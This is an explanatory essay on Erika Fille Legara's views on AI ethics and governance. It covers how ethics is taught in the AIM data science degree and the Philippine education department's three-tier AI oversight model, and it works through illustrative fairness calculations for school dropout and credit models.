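# Erika Fille Legara on AI ethics and responsible data science education

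## Erika Legara's work and the public record of her views

Erika Fille Legara is a Filipino physicist and data scientist. She was the founding director of the Master of Science in Data Science (MSDS) at the Asian Institute of Management (AIM), a business school in Manila. She now heads the Education Center for AI Research (ECAIR), which builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for the Philippine Department of Education (DepEd). She has argued publicly that ethics belongs in a data scientist's training, and that whoever builds an AI system should be able to show how it behaves and answer for the results. She has made this argument in parts, over several years and to different audiences.

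### From physics to government AI

Legara earned all three of her physics degrees at the University of the Philippines, finishing the doctorate in 2011, according to her own biography. From 2004 she belonged to the university's complexity science group. Complexity science is the study of systems with many interacting parts and no central controller, such as ant colonies, the immune system or a city. In *Complexity & the Philippine Society*, a two-part column for The Philippine Star, Legara (2012) recalled family and friends asking why a physics student was working on multilevel marketing and government procurement. Part of her dissertation dealt with how the news framed reproductive health and population. She wrote that society was the reason she had wanted to do complexity research.

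She then moved to Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), where her team used ridership at individual transit stations to study how land use relates to movement in the city, according to Asian Scientist's *Asia's Rising Scientists* (2022). AIM invited her back to the Philippines in 2016 to start a data science programme, and she joined the institute the following year. The MSDS opened in 2018 as the first degree of its kind in the country. The Manila chapter of WiMLDS, a network for women in machine learning and data science, credits her as the degree's chief designer. By 2022 she had led the training of more than 200 people at AIM, according to Asia Society's *Welcoming the 2022 Filipino Asia 21 Young Leaders* (2022). The Asian Institute of Management's staff page, *Erika Legara*, lists her as an associate professor on leave.

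Legara's government work developed alongside her teaching. On *Artificial intelligence*, a page of her website, she reports that the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) asked her and Christopher Monterola, one of her doctoral mentors, to draft a national AI strategy. On 3 July 2024, the department launched version 2.0 of the country's AI roadmap and a new Center for AI Research (CAIR), both with support from the Asian Development Bank (DTI, 2024). Legara became CAIR's managing director and chief AI and data officer. ECAIR followed on 20 February 2025, when the education department undertook to "sustain, deepen, and expand" CAIR's mission in schools (DepEd, 2025). In later sources, some writers use both names for the same body.

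At the launch, DepEd listed projects to distribute education vouchers, spot stunted and wasted (dangerously thin) pupils from images, and detect learners with disabilities, all of which affect children directly. Other projects are mostly clerical. One of them, SIGLA, automates school health reports and saves about 34,000 teachers a combined 60,000 hours a year, by DepEd's estimate (2026). That is less than two hours per teacher, but the department argues that small gains add up in a system with over 24 million learners.

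Legara has two interests relevant to her views on AI governance, meaning the policies, assigned responsibilities and enforcement an organisation uses to put its stated principles into practice. She sits on the board of the Philippine bank RCBC (Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation), according to Money20/20's speaker page *Dr Erika Fille Legara*. Banks commonly use automated scoring to decide who gets credit, so rules on AI could well affect a company she helps direct. Her post at ECAIR is probably the larger interest, because when she argues that governance helps innovation, she is also describing how her own centre works.

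### The multilevel marketing study

Legara's first warning to the public came out of her student research. In a multilevel marketing (MLM) company, members sell products and earn commissions on the activity of the people they recruit. A pyramid scheme has the same structure but sells nothing of value, so its money comes only from recruits. Promoters often point out how fast such a network can grow. If every member recruits two others, the fifth level down holds 2⁵ = 32 people, and the five levels together hold 62. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the twenty-seventh level alone would need about 134 million people, more than the population of the Philippines.

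A country's population limits how far a multilevel marketing company can recruit. Legara's group at the National Institute of Physics studied how recruitment behaves before it reaches that limit. In a conference paper, *Growth and robustness of multilevel marketing company*, Legara, Juanico and colleagues (2007) modeled recruitment as a branching process, in which each individual produces a random number of successors. The population grows while the average number of successors is above one and shrinks once it drops below. They checked the results against data from real companies and an agent-based simulation, which tracks many individual recruiters as they follow simple rules. Legara, Monterola and colleagues (2008) published the journal version as *Earning potential in multilevel marketing enterprises*.

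Legara (2013), in *Thinking through pyramid-like business schemes*, explained the mechanism to newspaper readers. The simulated society had the "small-world" property, meaning that a few acquaintances link any two people and one person's friends tend to be friends with each other. This overlap among friends slows recruitment. If a member signs up five friends who all know one another, none of the five has anyone left to ask in that circle. Recruitment slows even more in small towns, where nearly everyone already knows everyone else. In branching-process terms, the average number of new recruits per member falls as circles fill up, and the network stops growing exponentially long before its members have approached the whole country.

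In the 2008 paper, the team found that network growth "decelerates after reaching a size threshold" and that the distribution of earnings depends on the compensation plan. In a binary plan, each member has two places directly beneath them, and later recruits go further down. Earnings in these plans followed the Pareto or "80–20" pattern, in which about a fifth of the members take about four fifths of the money, and the newest members did worst. In a unilevel plan, a member can place any number of recruits directly beneath them. Earnings in these plans did not follow the Pareto pattern, and what a member could earn did not depend on their position in the network. The team reported that its results agreed well with field data from MLM companies in the Philippines.

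This supports a narrower claim than the one later attributed to it. Slower growth is fatal only to a business that depends on recruitment, and Legara made that distinction in her column. She set legitimate companies apart because their distributors earn mostly from selling products, and she attributed the unequal earnings to "certain" architectures. She did not mention that unilevel plans avoided this problem. Bookshelf PH, which published a book that profiles her, goes further in *Data Science as Nation-Building*, stating that she "proved" pyramid-type MLM schemes to be inherently unsustainable, a general conclusion that the paper does not reach.

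The column appeared in February 2013, nearly five years after the paper and shortly after the Aman Futures affair, in which a firm allegedly took 12 to 15 billion pesos from about 15,000 people. We cannot learn from a growth model whether such a warning keeps anyone out of the next scheme.

Still, the study is a fair introduction to how she works. She took a claim that promoters were making to the public, built a model that could contradict it, compared the model with data, and asked who bore the loss. She was not part of the system she was examining then, but at ECAIR she is, and the pupils, parents and teachers affected by its work have to rely on somebody else to examine it.

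### Data science as service to the country

By 2012, Legara was writing that this kind of work should serve the Philippines. In the complexity column, she hoped that natural and social scientists would work together on the "urgent socio-economic issues that plague our nation", and that better-grounded policy would follow. She argued that traffic jams, epidemics, poverty and corruption all depend on how people interact, so a country that understands those interactions can intervene more effectively.

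After Legara returned to the Philippines, her emphasis shifted to training people. PTV News' *Introducing data science as 'future' of policy making in PH* quotes her as wanting to "equip Filipinos" with analytical skills and saying it helps with nation-building if the country can "train the youth and make them aware that this area of study exists". The reporter, paraphrasing her, also gives nation-building as her reason for returning. These brief remarks explain why a researcher with a settled career in Singapore might choose to run a degree programme. By training new scientists every year, a programme can lead to more research than one scientist could do alone.

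The more polished version of this view comes from her publisher, Bookshelf PH, which put "Data Science as Nation-Building" in a title, called it her philosophy, and wrote that she held this view long before the profession became popular. Bookshelf PH's *The Power of Patterns in Data*, an extract from the book, traces her interest to first-hand experience of conflict and economic uncertainty. This material is promotional, though it may be accurate, and the 2012 column is better evidence for the early date.

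Bookshelf PH offers the first MSDS cohort as proof of impact, citing student projects in seven of the ten sectors that the labour department counts as key sources of jobs. The projects include classifying convenience-store products, predicting flight delays and telling healthy pigs from sick ones. They are useful, but in any other country they would count as ordinary commercial analytics. "Nation-building" in this loose sense covers nearly any competent work done in the Philippines. It also does little to address how a useful system can treat some people badly. A voucher model, for example, could raise enrolment nationwide and still pass over the families with the worst records. Legara's later arguments about governance address that gap, but good intentions toward the country are not evidence for them, so they need separate support.

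### What she has said, and where

The record of those later arguments is small and mixed. It consists of the following:

- AIM's curriculum pages for the MSDS. These are the institute's words, even where Legara designed what they describe.
- Course descriptions on Legara's website. One of them, for a course on data science in business, closes with "the fundamentals of data privacy and data/AI ethics".
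- Slides from 2023 for the Asian Development Bank, on responsible AI in places short of expertise and infrastructure.
- A talk at a forum on 11 June 2025, where she warned of "discrimination, misinformation, exclusion" in the absence of governance, as reported in PIDS's *AI without rules can harm the public, experts warn*, from the Philippine Institute for Development Studies.
- Legara's undated essay *The Shape of Responsible AI*, the longest statement in her own words.
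- Quotations in press articles and government announcements, usually a sentence or two.
- The Philippine Star columns of 2012 and 2013, which predate her AI work and do not discuss AI ethics.

The official announcements need the most careful reading because they mix Legara's words with her employer's. In February 2026 DepEd published a four-part framework for expanding AI in public schools: technical readiness, clear ownership within the department, governance mechanisms embedded in the design, and transparent implementation. The framework is institutional policy, while Legara's own contribution to the statement is a remark that a partnership with EdTech Hub, an education research group, keeps her team from "building in isolation". Two months later Daily Tribune's *DepEd unveils AI suite to modernize school management* (2026) paraphrased her view that the main challenge is linking disconnected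 data systems, a point about planning and efficiency more than ethics.

The essay came out of an Eisenhower Fellowship, a programme that brings professionals from other countries to the United States to meet people in their field. Legara spent six weeks in sixteen US cities and towns, talking to researchers, founders, regulators, company leaders and civil society groups. She drew six insights from these conversations: innovation and governance can support each other; a governance model that works in one institution cannot simply be scaled up to a country; borrowed frameworks need adapting to local conditions; small steps tend to last longer than grand plans; auditing connects principles to practice; and people come to trust systems they can question.

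Legara calls the essay a synthesis and writes that "the ideas here are not mine alone". She does not name the people whose remarks she repeats, so a reader cannot tell whether a point came from a regulator or from a company with a commercial interest. She also does not describe how she chose whom to meet. These gaps limit what the essay can prove, and it is best read as a practitioner's considered opinion, informed by running CAIR and by reading the EU's AI Act and several other frameworks. She describes its six points as working principles, not a full roadmap. According to Eisenhower Fellowships' *2025 Annual Report*, she will establish a framework for auditing algorithms, which means checking a system and the process around it against stated requirements. In the essay, she describes auditing as a bridge that "we're still collectively building".

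### Five terms and an example

In the essay, Legara asks what "this system is fair" means in practice and leaves the question open. Her terms have fairly standard meanings, though, and one of ECAIR's own projects helps illustrate them. Project Sabay is an app that helps teachers judge, in about 15 minutes, whether a Grade 2 pupil may need further assessment for learning or communication difficulties. One of the tools teachers use now can take up to two hours per child, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd expands testing of AI screening tool for Grade 2 pupils* (2026). The numbers and failures below are invented for illustration.

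**Bias** is a systematic error in data or a model that affects some groups more than others. For example, an app that developers tested mainly on children who speak Filipino at home would be biased if it often overlooked difficulties in children who speak another language. If it made the same number of mistakes at random, it would be inaccurate but not biased.

**Fairness** is the requirement that a system should not treat groups differently without good reason. It can be measured in several ways, and the same system can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. For example, an app meant to identify pupils who need help might flag 14 pupils in each of two language groups of 100. The share of pupils flagged is the same in both groups. But if ten children in each group need help, and the app catches nine of them in the first group and only five in the second, it misses five times as many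 in the second group.

**Transparency** means that people outside the team that built a system can see how it works and what it does. For Sabay, a parent could find out what the app measures and why it flagged her son, and an outside researcher could look up how often it is wrong for each group.

**Accountability** means that a named person or body must answer for what the system does and can be made to correct it. Transparency would let the researcher discover the five missed children, and accountability would give her an office with the duty and power to act on the finding. Newsbytes.PH names two DepEd units in connection with the app, ECAIR and the division for student inclusion, so someone would have to decide which of them answers for a missed child.

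**AI governance** covers the arrangements that put the rest into practice. In a school system, it might include a rule against placing pupils in a special programme solely on the app's recommendation, an official who checks that schools follow the rule, and a consequence for those that don't.

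## How ethics is taught in the AIM data science degree

Rules like these help only if the people building a system can recognise a problem before it reaches a school. Legara's most direct chance to train them was the MSDS, which she designed before she moved into government. AIM has changed the place of ethics in the degree at least twice since the programme opened, and research on ethics teaching only partly supports any of the arrangements it has tried.

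### Structure and learning goals

Full-time students finish the MSDS in 15 months and part-time students in 24. They complete at least 47 units, according to the Asian Institute of Management's *Academic Experience*. The technical core includes programming, mathematics, statistics, machine learning, data mining, network science and cloud computing. Business courses such as marketing, financial management and leadership make up nearly a quarter of the units. Students also choose electives and complete a six-unit capstone, in which teams work on a problem from a company, government agency or international organisation.

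The Asian Institute of Management (AIM) sets four learning goals on its *Master of Science in Data Science* programme page for the June 2026 intake. Graduates should be "critical data-driven thinkers and decision-makers", data science practitioners, effective communicators, and "ethical and effective team players". In *Academic Experience*, AIM explains the last goal as "collaborating effectively and ethically within diverse teams". This goal is narrower than Legara's public argument, which is mostly about people outside the team, such as a pupil whom a screening app overlooks.

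### How the course list changed

*Master of Science in Data Science (MSDS)*, an entry in an online course directory, gives an early course list for 2019–20. The list includes data privacy but no ethics course, and the expected graduate outcomes include generating "business value" but nothing about ethics. The Asian Institute of Management later published a course list with a separate course on ethics and law, and another with ethics moved into the introductory course.

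| Course list | Introductory course in data science | Separate ethics course |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Intro to Data Science and the Fundamentals of Data Privacy | None |
| Undated, with 56 finished capstones | Introduction to Data Science | Ethics and Law in AI, in term 5 |
| Undated, with over 65 finished capstones | Introduction to Data Science and Ethical AI | None |
| Undated recent article | Data Science and Ethical AI | None mentioned |

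The order of the two middle versions is inferred from the capstone counts, since the number of finished projects can only go up. AIM gives no reason for the change in either version. It may have wanted students to study ethics earlier or needed the units for something else.

Ethics is also taught earlier now. Students used to take Ethics and Law in AI in the same term as the second half of the capstone, when they had probably already settled on a client, a dataset and a method. The newer course comes at the start of the degree, before they have studied machine learning. In its recent article *Learning Data Science From Day One*, AIM describes the course's purpose as introducing the "responsibilities and boundaries that govern how data is used in practice". No required course now has "law" in its title, although lecturers may still cover the subject.

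### What Legara designed and taught

The Asian Institute of Management's profile *Prof. Erika Fille T. Legara*, from her time as director of the degree, credits her with both designing and implementing it. The statement beside her name praises the "proper fusion of technology, business, and management courses". It does not mention ethics, and presents the degree as a remedy for the common business problem of technical experts who cannot give decision-makers advice they can act on.

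In *Intro to Data Science*, Legara describes a one-unit course she teaches on what data science and AI are "and what they're not". Visiting practitioners explain how companies plan their use of data, build teams and run into trouble. Students also learn how data moves through an organisation, and the course closes with privacy and ethics. This suggests that MSDS students could learn some ethics even when no course title contained the word. The amount was small, because one unit is about 2% of the 47-unit degree and ethics shared that unit with several other topics.

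Later material should be attributed to AIM more than to Legara. By mid-2025 she was on leave and Kenneth Co was directing the programme, according to the Asian Institute of Management's *Data Science* faculty list. Christian Alis succeeded him on 1 July 2025, according to the institute's announcement, *Professor Christian Alis, PhD Named Academic Program Director*. The 2026 programme page therefore dates from after her directorship. The two middle course lists have no dates, so it is unclear whether Legara or a successor approved the move from a separate ethics course to a combined one.

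### Inside technical courses or in a course of its own

Educators disagree about whether to embed ethics in technical teaching or give it a separate course. Much of the case for embedding appears in Weaver (2026), in *Beyond technical fixes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow for which she interviewed nine data scientists. The argument has four premises:

1. Data scientists make ethical choices throughout a project, including when they pick a dataset or decide which errors matter most.
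2. These choices look technical at the time, so people who have not learned to notice them will make them by default. One interviewee said the usual failure was "not even considering" ethics, rather than reasoning badly about it.
3. People learn to notice such choices by practising on the kind of work in which they arise.
4. A separate course encourages students to see ethics as something outside their real subject. Another interviewee described the ethics course as one that "you need to do, and hate doing".

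If all four premises hold, ethics belongs in the machine learning and data mining courses themselves. The third premise is the least secure. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a position paper in favour of embedding ethics, acknowledges that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has tested whether students in computing theory courses carry ethical reasoning into later technical courses.

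One argument for a separate ethics course is that technical exercises rarely bring up some of the material. A student can spend a term improving a model's accuracy without learning what privacy law requires, why two definitions of fairness conflict, or when to turn a client down. Teaching these topics takes time and expertise, and many data science lecturers trained in something else. If a department asks all of them to cover a little ethics, each can assume that a colleague has done it. One of Weaver's interviewees, at a university where several departments teach data science, asked "who takes responsibility for an ethics course?" A separate course makes that responsibility clear, and having a syllabus and a grade makes it harder to drop quietly.

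A degree can do both, and the older MSDS list allowed for that. The newer combined course is a compromise with some of the weaknesses of each approach. It has less room for ethics than a full course and comes too early for students to practise on their own models.

AIM says that ethics continues into the technical work. Its article *Academic Inflation or Investment?* gives the example of a house-price model, where students ask what happens if an algorithm unintentionally excludes low-income communities. It also describes capstones with hospitals on predicting how many intensive-care beds would be full, where students had to work with incomplete records and think about the consequences of their solutions. These are good examples of teaching ethics within technical work, but the article is promotional and does not describe an assignment or how lecturers graded it.

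### Ethical choices in a capstone

The capstone is probably the best place in the degree to practise ethics, because a real client wants something from the students. Organisations submit problems, student teams write proposals, and the organisations and AIM's data scientists review them and award the projects. Two advisers then guide each team. In the author's illustration, which is not an AIM project, an appliance chain that sells refrigerators on instalment asks students for a model that predicts which customers will miss payments.

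At the proposal stage, the team needs to know what the chain will do with the predictions. It could offer risky customers a longer payment schedule or refuse them credit. The same model serves both purposes, but the consequences for customers are very different. Because teams bid for projects, they can write limits on use into the proposal or decline to bid.

**Data collection.** The chain has addresses and phone numbers that customers gave for delivery, and the team has to ask whether it may use them to judge creditworthiness. The payment records cover only people the chain approved. If its staff used to turn away applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the records contain no evidence that those applicants would have paid.

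**Modelling.** The model gives each customer a probability *p* of default, and someone must choose the cut-off for refusal. Suppose a default costs the chain 10,000 pesos and a customer who pays brings in 1,000 pesos of profit. The chain does best by refusing credit when

10,000*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above about 9%. Among customers with a 10% risk, it would refuse ten people to avoid one default, and nine of them would have paid. The formula leaves out what those nine lose. If the team counts the loss of a refrigerator as 2,000 pesos for each customer who would have paid, the right-hand side becomes 3,000(1 − *p*) and the cut-off rises to about 23%. A student who treats the cut-off as a purely technical setting has already decided that the customers' losses count for nothing.

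At deployment, the team must decide whether shop staff can overrule the model, what to tell refused customers, and who will check for errors after the students graduate. It should also ask whether the chain may reuse the scores for another purpose, such as screening job applicants.

AIM reports the results of its capstones mainly in money. Based on estimates from the partner organisations, it put the potential return from 56 finished projects at 4.43 billion pesos (about US$80 million). When more than 65 projects were finished, the figure was 4.7 billion pesos (about US$85 million). *Learning Data Science From Day One* gives only US$40 million. That matches an earlier estimate for the 2020 projects alone, so AIM may have reused an old number.

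These are estimates of potential value and do not measure how many partners used a model or how much it earned them. AIM notes that they exclude the social and economic effects of policy projects. They also omit any losses to people outside the partner organisation. In the appliance example, the 9% cut-off would give the client the higher return, so a team that argued for 23% would look less successful by this measure. A count of projects that students changed or turned down on ethical grounds would be a better measure of the fourth learning goal.

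### Whether ethics teaching changes what people do

Researchers usually evaluate ethics teaching by asking students about their attitudes. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) instead asked how students choose where to apply for work. They surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from programmes with required ethics teaching. Respondents ranked six listed considerations in choosing a job, with 1 as the most important. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. Some respondents had applied to a company linked to a practice that worried them. When the team showed them examples of the company's conduct, only 55% said this made them less likely to apply.

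The survey had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so it cannot show that the teaching had no effect. Many respondents were desperate for work, which no course can fix. The finding about course content may be more useful to AIM. Abdalla and colleagues read syllabuses from the institutions that supplied 60% of respondents and found only one that explicitly treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities of their own. A capstone puts students in that position for a few months.

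Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, compared people who had taken an ethics or professionalism course with people who had not. They developed a questionnaire with 474 US-based computing students and professionals, then tested it on a second sample of 464. After adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and student status, they found that people who had taken a course were more confident in their ability to handle ethical issues (β = 0.30) and in their workplaces' willingness to respond (β = 0.27). β measures the strength of an association, and zero means none.

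The same people also leaned further towards techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve social problems (β = 0.17). That scale included the statement that biases in datasets "can always be corrected with the right techniques". A technical degree risks encouraging this belief, because a lecturer may find it easiest to present fairness as one more number to optimise. However, the survey captured a single point in time, and confident people may be more likely to take such courses. It also did not separate embedded teaching from stand-alone courses.

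Abdalla and colleagues summarise two studies of embedded ethics teaching by Horton and colleagues, from 2022 and 2023. First-year students reported more interest in ethics and more confidence in dealing with it after a module inside a technical course. Adding more modules in the same semester did not raise their confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, but rose again after a later module. If MSDS students respond similarly, the effect of a single course in term 1 will have faded by the capstone, and AIM would do better to return to ethics briefly in every term.

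In an older experiment, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers write algorithms to predict people's mathematics performance. They randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of ethical issues and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then examined 8.2 million predictions. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. About a third of the benefit of better data came about because engineers who received it worked harder and responded more to incentives. This favours teaching students to question and improve a dataset, which they can practise on a client's messy records, over appealing to their good intentions.

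### Individual virtue and structural harm

Weaver thinks that improving the usual ethics teaching would not be enough. Professional codes and lessons in good character address choices that an individual controls, but she argues that many harms come instead from who owns the data, who sets the goal and who has no say. A conscientious data scientist can therefore do careful work on a system that worsens an existing injustice. In the appliance example, an honest student could build the 9% model without error. Weaver wants students to do a "power analysis" of each project, asking who benefits and who might be harmed, and to see themselves as political actors.

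Weaver's interviews support part of this. Almost all of the nine interviewees felt that their training had left them poorly prepared, and one said "woefully unprepared". But she recruited them through her professional network, all of them had taught data science, and interviews cannot show that political education would change anyone's work. One self-described libertarian also objected to "making everyone conform to the same ethical programme" and said that the dominant ethics in the field was corporate and American. That objection has some force in Manila, and Legara argues that borrowed frameworks need adapting. It is a stronger objection to Weaver's call for "critical activism" than to power analysis, because students with opposing politics can agree on who stands to lose from a model and still disagree about what to do.

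Weaver praises university law clinics, where students handle real cases under supervision, and writes that data science "currently has no equivalent". AIM's MSDS capstone comes close, with live projects and two advisers per team. Students in AIM's current class profile also average eight years of work experience, which may make them more ready to challenge a client than the job-seekers in Abdalla's survey. The important difference is that a law clinic typically represents the person with the problem, while a capstone team works for the organisation that holds the data. AIM could narrow that gap by requiring a power analysis in every proposal and assigning one adviser to speak for the people the model will affect.

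AIM could also test whether its teaching works. Some cohorts took Ethics and Law in AI, others took the combined course, and both groups wrote capstone proposals. AIM could compare how often each group questioned a client's data, changed what a model would predict, or asked for a way to appeal the model's decisions. The comparison would be rough because other parts of the curriculum also changed, but it would measure what students do when working for a client.

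## Accountability, fairness and transparency as duties of practitioners

A graduate who spots a problem in a dataset can do little about it if nobody in the organisation has the job of fixing it. In a talk on 11 June 2025, Legara argued that ethical principles protect people only once somebody has a duty to act on them. She was speaking at the University of the Philippines' Diliman campus, at a symposium the university held with a research network of the Philippine Institute for Development Studies (PIDS).

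### From principles to assigned duties

Ordinary school software could cause the discrimination, misinformation and exclusion she warned of there. A model that predicts which pupils will drop out might overlook more children in one region than in another. GovInsider's *The Philippines looking to reform education sector with AI and connectivity* describes SALIKSeek as a chatbot that gives education staff quicker access to data. The chatbot might return a wrong enrolment figure that ends up in a budget. A family without internet access might lose a benefit that it can claim only online.

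"Governance begins where principles leave off," Legara said, in PIDS's report of the talk. Without clear policies, assigned responsibility and enforcement, she added, "it is all academic and just theory". Her argument was brief, but it can be set out in steps:

1. People can agree on a principle such as fairness without deciding who will do anything about it.
2. Work that belongs to nobody in particular tends to go undone.
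3. A system can start to cause harm at any stage of its lifecycle, from design and testing to deployment and retirement.
4. An organisation therefore has to assign ethical duties at every stage and enforce them.

The dropout model easily supports the third premise. Its designers must decide whether a child who moves to another school counts as a dropout. After deployment, a change in how schools record attendance could make an accurate model unreliable. After the model is retired, its risk scores could stay in pupils' files and influence teachers who do not know where the scores came from.

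The second premise has exceptions, since conscientious people often check things nobody asked them to check. But an organisation cannot count on this. If the only person who compares error rates between regions changes jobs, the comparison stops and her colleagues may not notice.

The argument also depends on practitioners having authority, which Legara did not spell out. A data scientist with a duty to make a model fair cannot carry it out if another office controls the data and a third has already announced the launch date, and would only end up taking the blame. Legara may have had such problems in mind when she told the same audience that AI is "not just a technology problem" and that "most of it is a people problem", as Angelo reported in *‘AI SANS RULES IS HARMFUL’*.

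### ECAIR's three tiers

Legara presented her own centre's arrangements as an example of assigned duties. ECAIR divides the work into three tiers:

1. Developers and data scientists carry out daily compliance checks on the systems they are building.
2. Risk and documentation teams review that work.
3. An AI Governance Council provides strategic oversight, particularly of high-risk projects.

Separating these jobs makes sense. Developers know a system best, but they also have deadlines and are naturally attached to what they have made. A reviewer knows less about the code but has less to lose by asking for better evidence. A council can settle questions that neither group should decide alone, such as whether a useful but flawed system should be used in schools.

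The model resembles the "three lines" approach common in banks, where operating staff manage risks, specialist risk teams oversee them, and internal auditors report independently to the board. Legara sits on a bank's board, though the resemblance may be a coincidence. The main difference is that the third tier here is a council that guides projects rather than an auditor who examines them afterwards. Neither PIDS nor Angelo reports who sits on ECAIR's council or whether it can stop a project. Without that power, the council would be only advisory, and the enforcement Legara argues for would be missing where the risks are greatest.

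She gave the model four objectives: innovation that serves the public, technical and ethical rigour, "internal accountability systems", and the trust of stakeholders. Internal systems can make a developer fully accountable to a manager and still leave a parent with nobody to complain to.

Legara also wants controls to be proportionate to risk. Project TALINO, for example, gives the education department an up-to-date view of school facilities (Manila Bulletin, 2025). An error might send a repair crew to the wrong school, which is fairly easy to correct, so daily checks and a short written record may be enough. A model used to identify pupils at risk of dropping out should go through all three tiers, because missing a pupil can affect the rest of that child's life.

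The difficulty is deciding which projects are high-risk. Developers have a reason to choose a low rating because it saves them work. The rating can also become outdated. If officials began using TALINO's data to decide which schools to close, the same software would need much stricter controls. It would be safer for the second tier to assign the rating and review it whenever the use changes.

Legara said that governance should do all this "while never stalling the value we are supposed to create". The more reasonable reading is that a project's value already accounts for the harm it does, so delaying a harmful system does not stall any value. Taken literally, the sentence conflicts with having a council, since a council that takes high-risk projects seriously will sometimes delay one, but a manager with a launch date could easily quote it that way.

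### Innovation and governance as partners

In *The Shape of Responsible AI*, Legara argues that organisations don't have to choose between innovation and governance. She borrows a comparison with Formula 1 from someone she met on her fellowship. A driver wins by anticipating the curves, adjusting in time and staying in control at high speed, not by accelerating all the way round. She argues that governance gives AI projects the same control. She bases this on her experience at CAIR, where a shared framework makes running several high-risk projects at once "far less chaotic".

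This is plausible for a team that would otherwise argue about the same questions on every project. The education department would also save no time with a system that it had to withdraw after a scandal. The education secretary, Sonny Angara, has raised a related concern. According to Manila Bulletin, he acknowledged that education systems abroad had adopted AI too quickly and then faced a backlash over accountability and trust.

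Eugene Rex Jalao of the University of the Philippines' AI programme took a more cautious view of rules at the same symposium. "Too much regulation will stifle innovation," he said, according to Angelo. He preferred ethical frameworks, responsible stakeholders and continuous evaluation of models. His views and Legara's overlap, because he also called for accountability and robust protections, and she wants light controls for low-risk work. They differ mainly over enforcement. Jalao relies more on organisations to act responsibly, while Legara thinks stated beliefs need enforcing.

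The racing comparison has two weaknesses. A driver who takes a corner too fast is usually among the first to suffer, but the people who build a school system are not the ones harmed by its mistakes. Racing cars are also inspected by officials from outside the team, who can disqualify them, so the comparison supports outside inspection as well as good steering.

### Auditing and a worked fairness check

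Legara sees auditing as a way to connect intention with performance, because until people can check a system's behaviour, she writes, they are "guessing with confidence". She quotes advice to developers to "just do your homework", so that they can answer when customers ask how a system works. In her view, an audit includes not only technical tests but also finding out who is affected, following decisions from one team to another, testing whether safeguards work as expected, and making sure that people remain accountable as the system grows.

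A dropout model is a good test of this idea, and ECAIR has one called Talaan, which flags learners at risk of dropping out. The education department plans to expand it to 300 schools, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DepEd to expand AI tools for early screening, dropout prevention in 2027* (2026). The numbers below are hypothetical and do not describe Talaan. In this example, a model screens 1,000 pupils, and its developers later check which of the flagged and unflagged pupils dropped out.

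| | Urban pupils | Rural pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 700 | 300 |
| Flagged by the model | 112 (16%) | 48 (16%) |
| Dropped out | 70 (10%) | 60 (20%) |
| Flagged and dropped out | 56 | 30 |
| Share of dropouts found | 80% | 50% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 50% | 62.5% |

Like the screening app in the earlier example, the model passes one fairness measure and fails another. It flags 16% of each group but finds 80% of the urban pupils who drop out and only 50% of the rural ones. It misses 14 urban dropouts and 30 rural ones, although there are fewer than half as many rural pupils as urban pupils. The gap of 30 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 46 points.

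The results conflict because rural pupils in this example are twice as likely to drop out. For any group, let *f* be the share of pupils flagged, *r* the share of flags that are correct, *d* the share of pupils who drop out, and *c* the share of dropouts found. Then

*f* × *r* = *c* × *d*,

because each side is the share of all pupils whom the model correctly flagged. For urban pupils, 0.16 × 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.1 both equal 0.08. For rural pupils, 0.16 × 0.625 and 0.5 × 0.2 both equal 0.10.

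The two groups have different dropout rates. This means that no model that finds any dropouts can flag the same share of pupils in both groups, find the same share of dropouts and be correct in the same share of its flags, however good its developers are. For a model to flag 16% of each group and find 80% of each group's dropouts, all 48 of its rural flags would have to be correct. If rural flags stayed at 62.5% correct, it would have to flag about 77 rural pupils, or 26% of them, to find 48 of the 60 dropouts. Somebody could then complain that it singles out rural children.

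This is a serious objection to any promise that a system will be "fair". An organisation can choose the measure on which its model looks best and report only that one. Legara acknowledges in her essay that auditing is "one of the hardest parts of oversight" and that its standards and benchmarks are still evolving. She does not choose a definition of fairness, so practitioners must still decide which one to use.

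The consequences of a flag should guide that decision. UNICEF's *Building a predictive early warning system for school dropout in India* describes a project in which schools can follow up with families, support attendance and offer remedial lessons, and teachers and education authorities lead the decisions. If a flag brings such help, a missed pupil usually loses more than one who gets an unnecessary visit, so the share of dropouts found is the better measure, and this model fails by that measure.

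If schools used flags to steer pupils away from demanding courses, wrong flags would matter more. The model wrongly flags urban and rural pupils at fairly similar rates, 56 of the 630 urban pupils who stay in school (8.9%) and 18 of the 240 rural ones (7.5%).

### What each tier would have to decide

In ECAIR's model, the developers would be the first to find the gap, if they calculated results for each group. They would then look for a cause. For instance, rural schools might send in attendance records several weeks late, so the warning signs reach the model only after a child has left. The developers could fix that by changing how the data arrives or training the model on signs that appear earlier. They should not decide by themselves that 50% is good enough.

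The risk and documentation team would ask why the developers chose their measure and whether they chose it before seeing the results. It should reject a report that contains only the two 16% figures. It would also record the gap so that a later team could tell whether a new version had improved.

The AI Governance Council would decide whether to launch, and fairness between groups is only part of that decision. If rural teachers working without the model would spot 20 of the 60 children, a model that finds 30 may still help rural pupils, even though it helps urban pupils more. Launching only in cities would end the unequal flagging but leave rural schools without the model. The council could instead approve the model on condition that rural schools get extra staff to look for children it misses and that the developers narrow the gap by a set date.

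If schools can afford only 160 family visits, flagging 77 rural pupils instead of 48 would take 29 visits away from urban pupils. A data scientist can estimate how many children each option would reach, but has no special authority to decide who should go without a visit.

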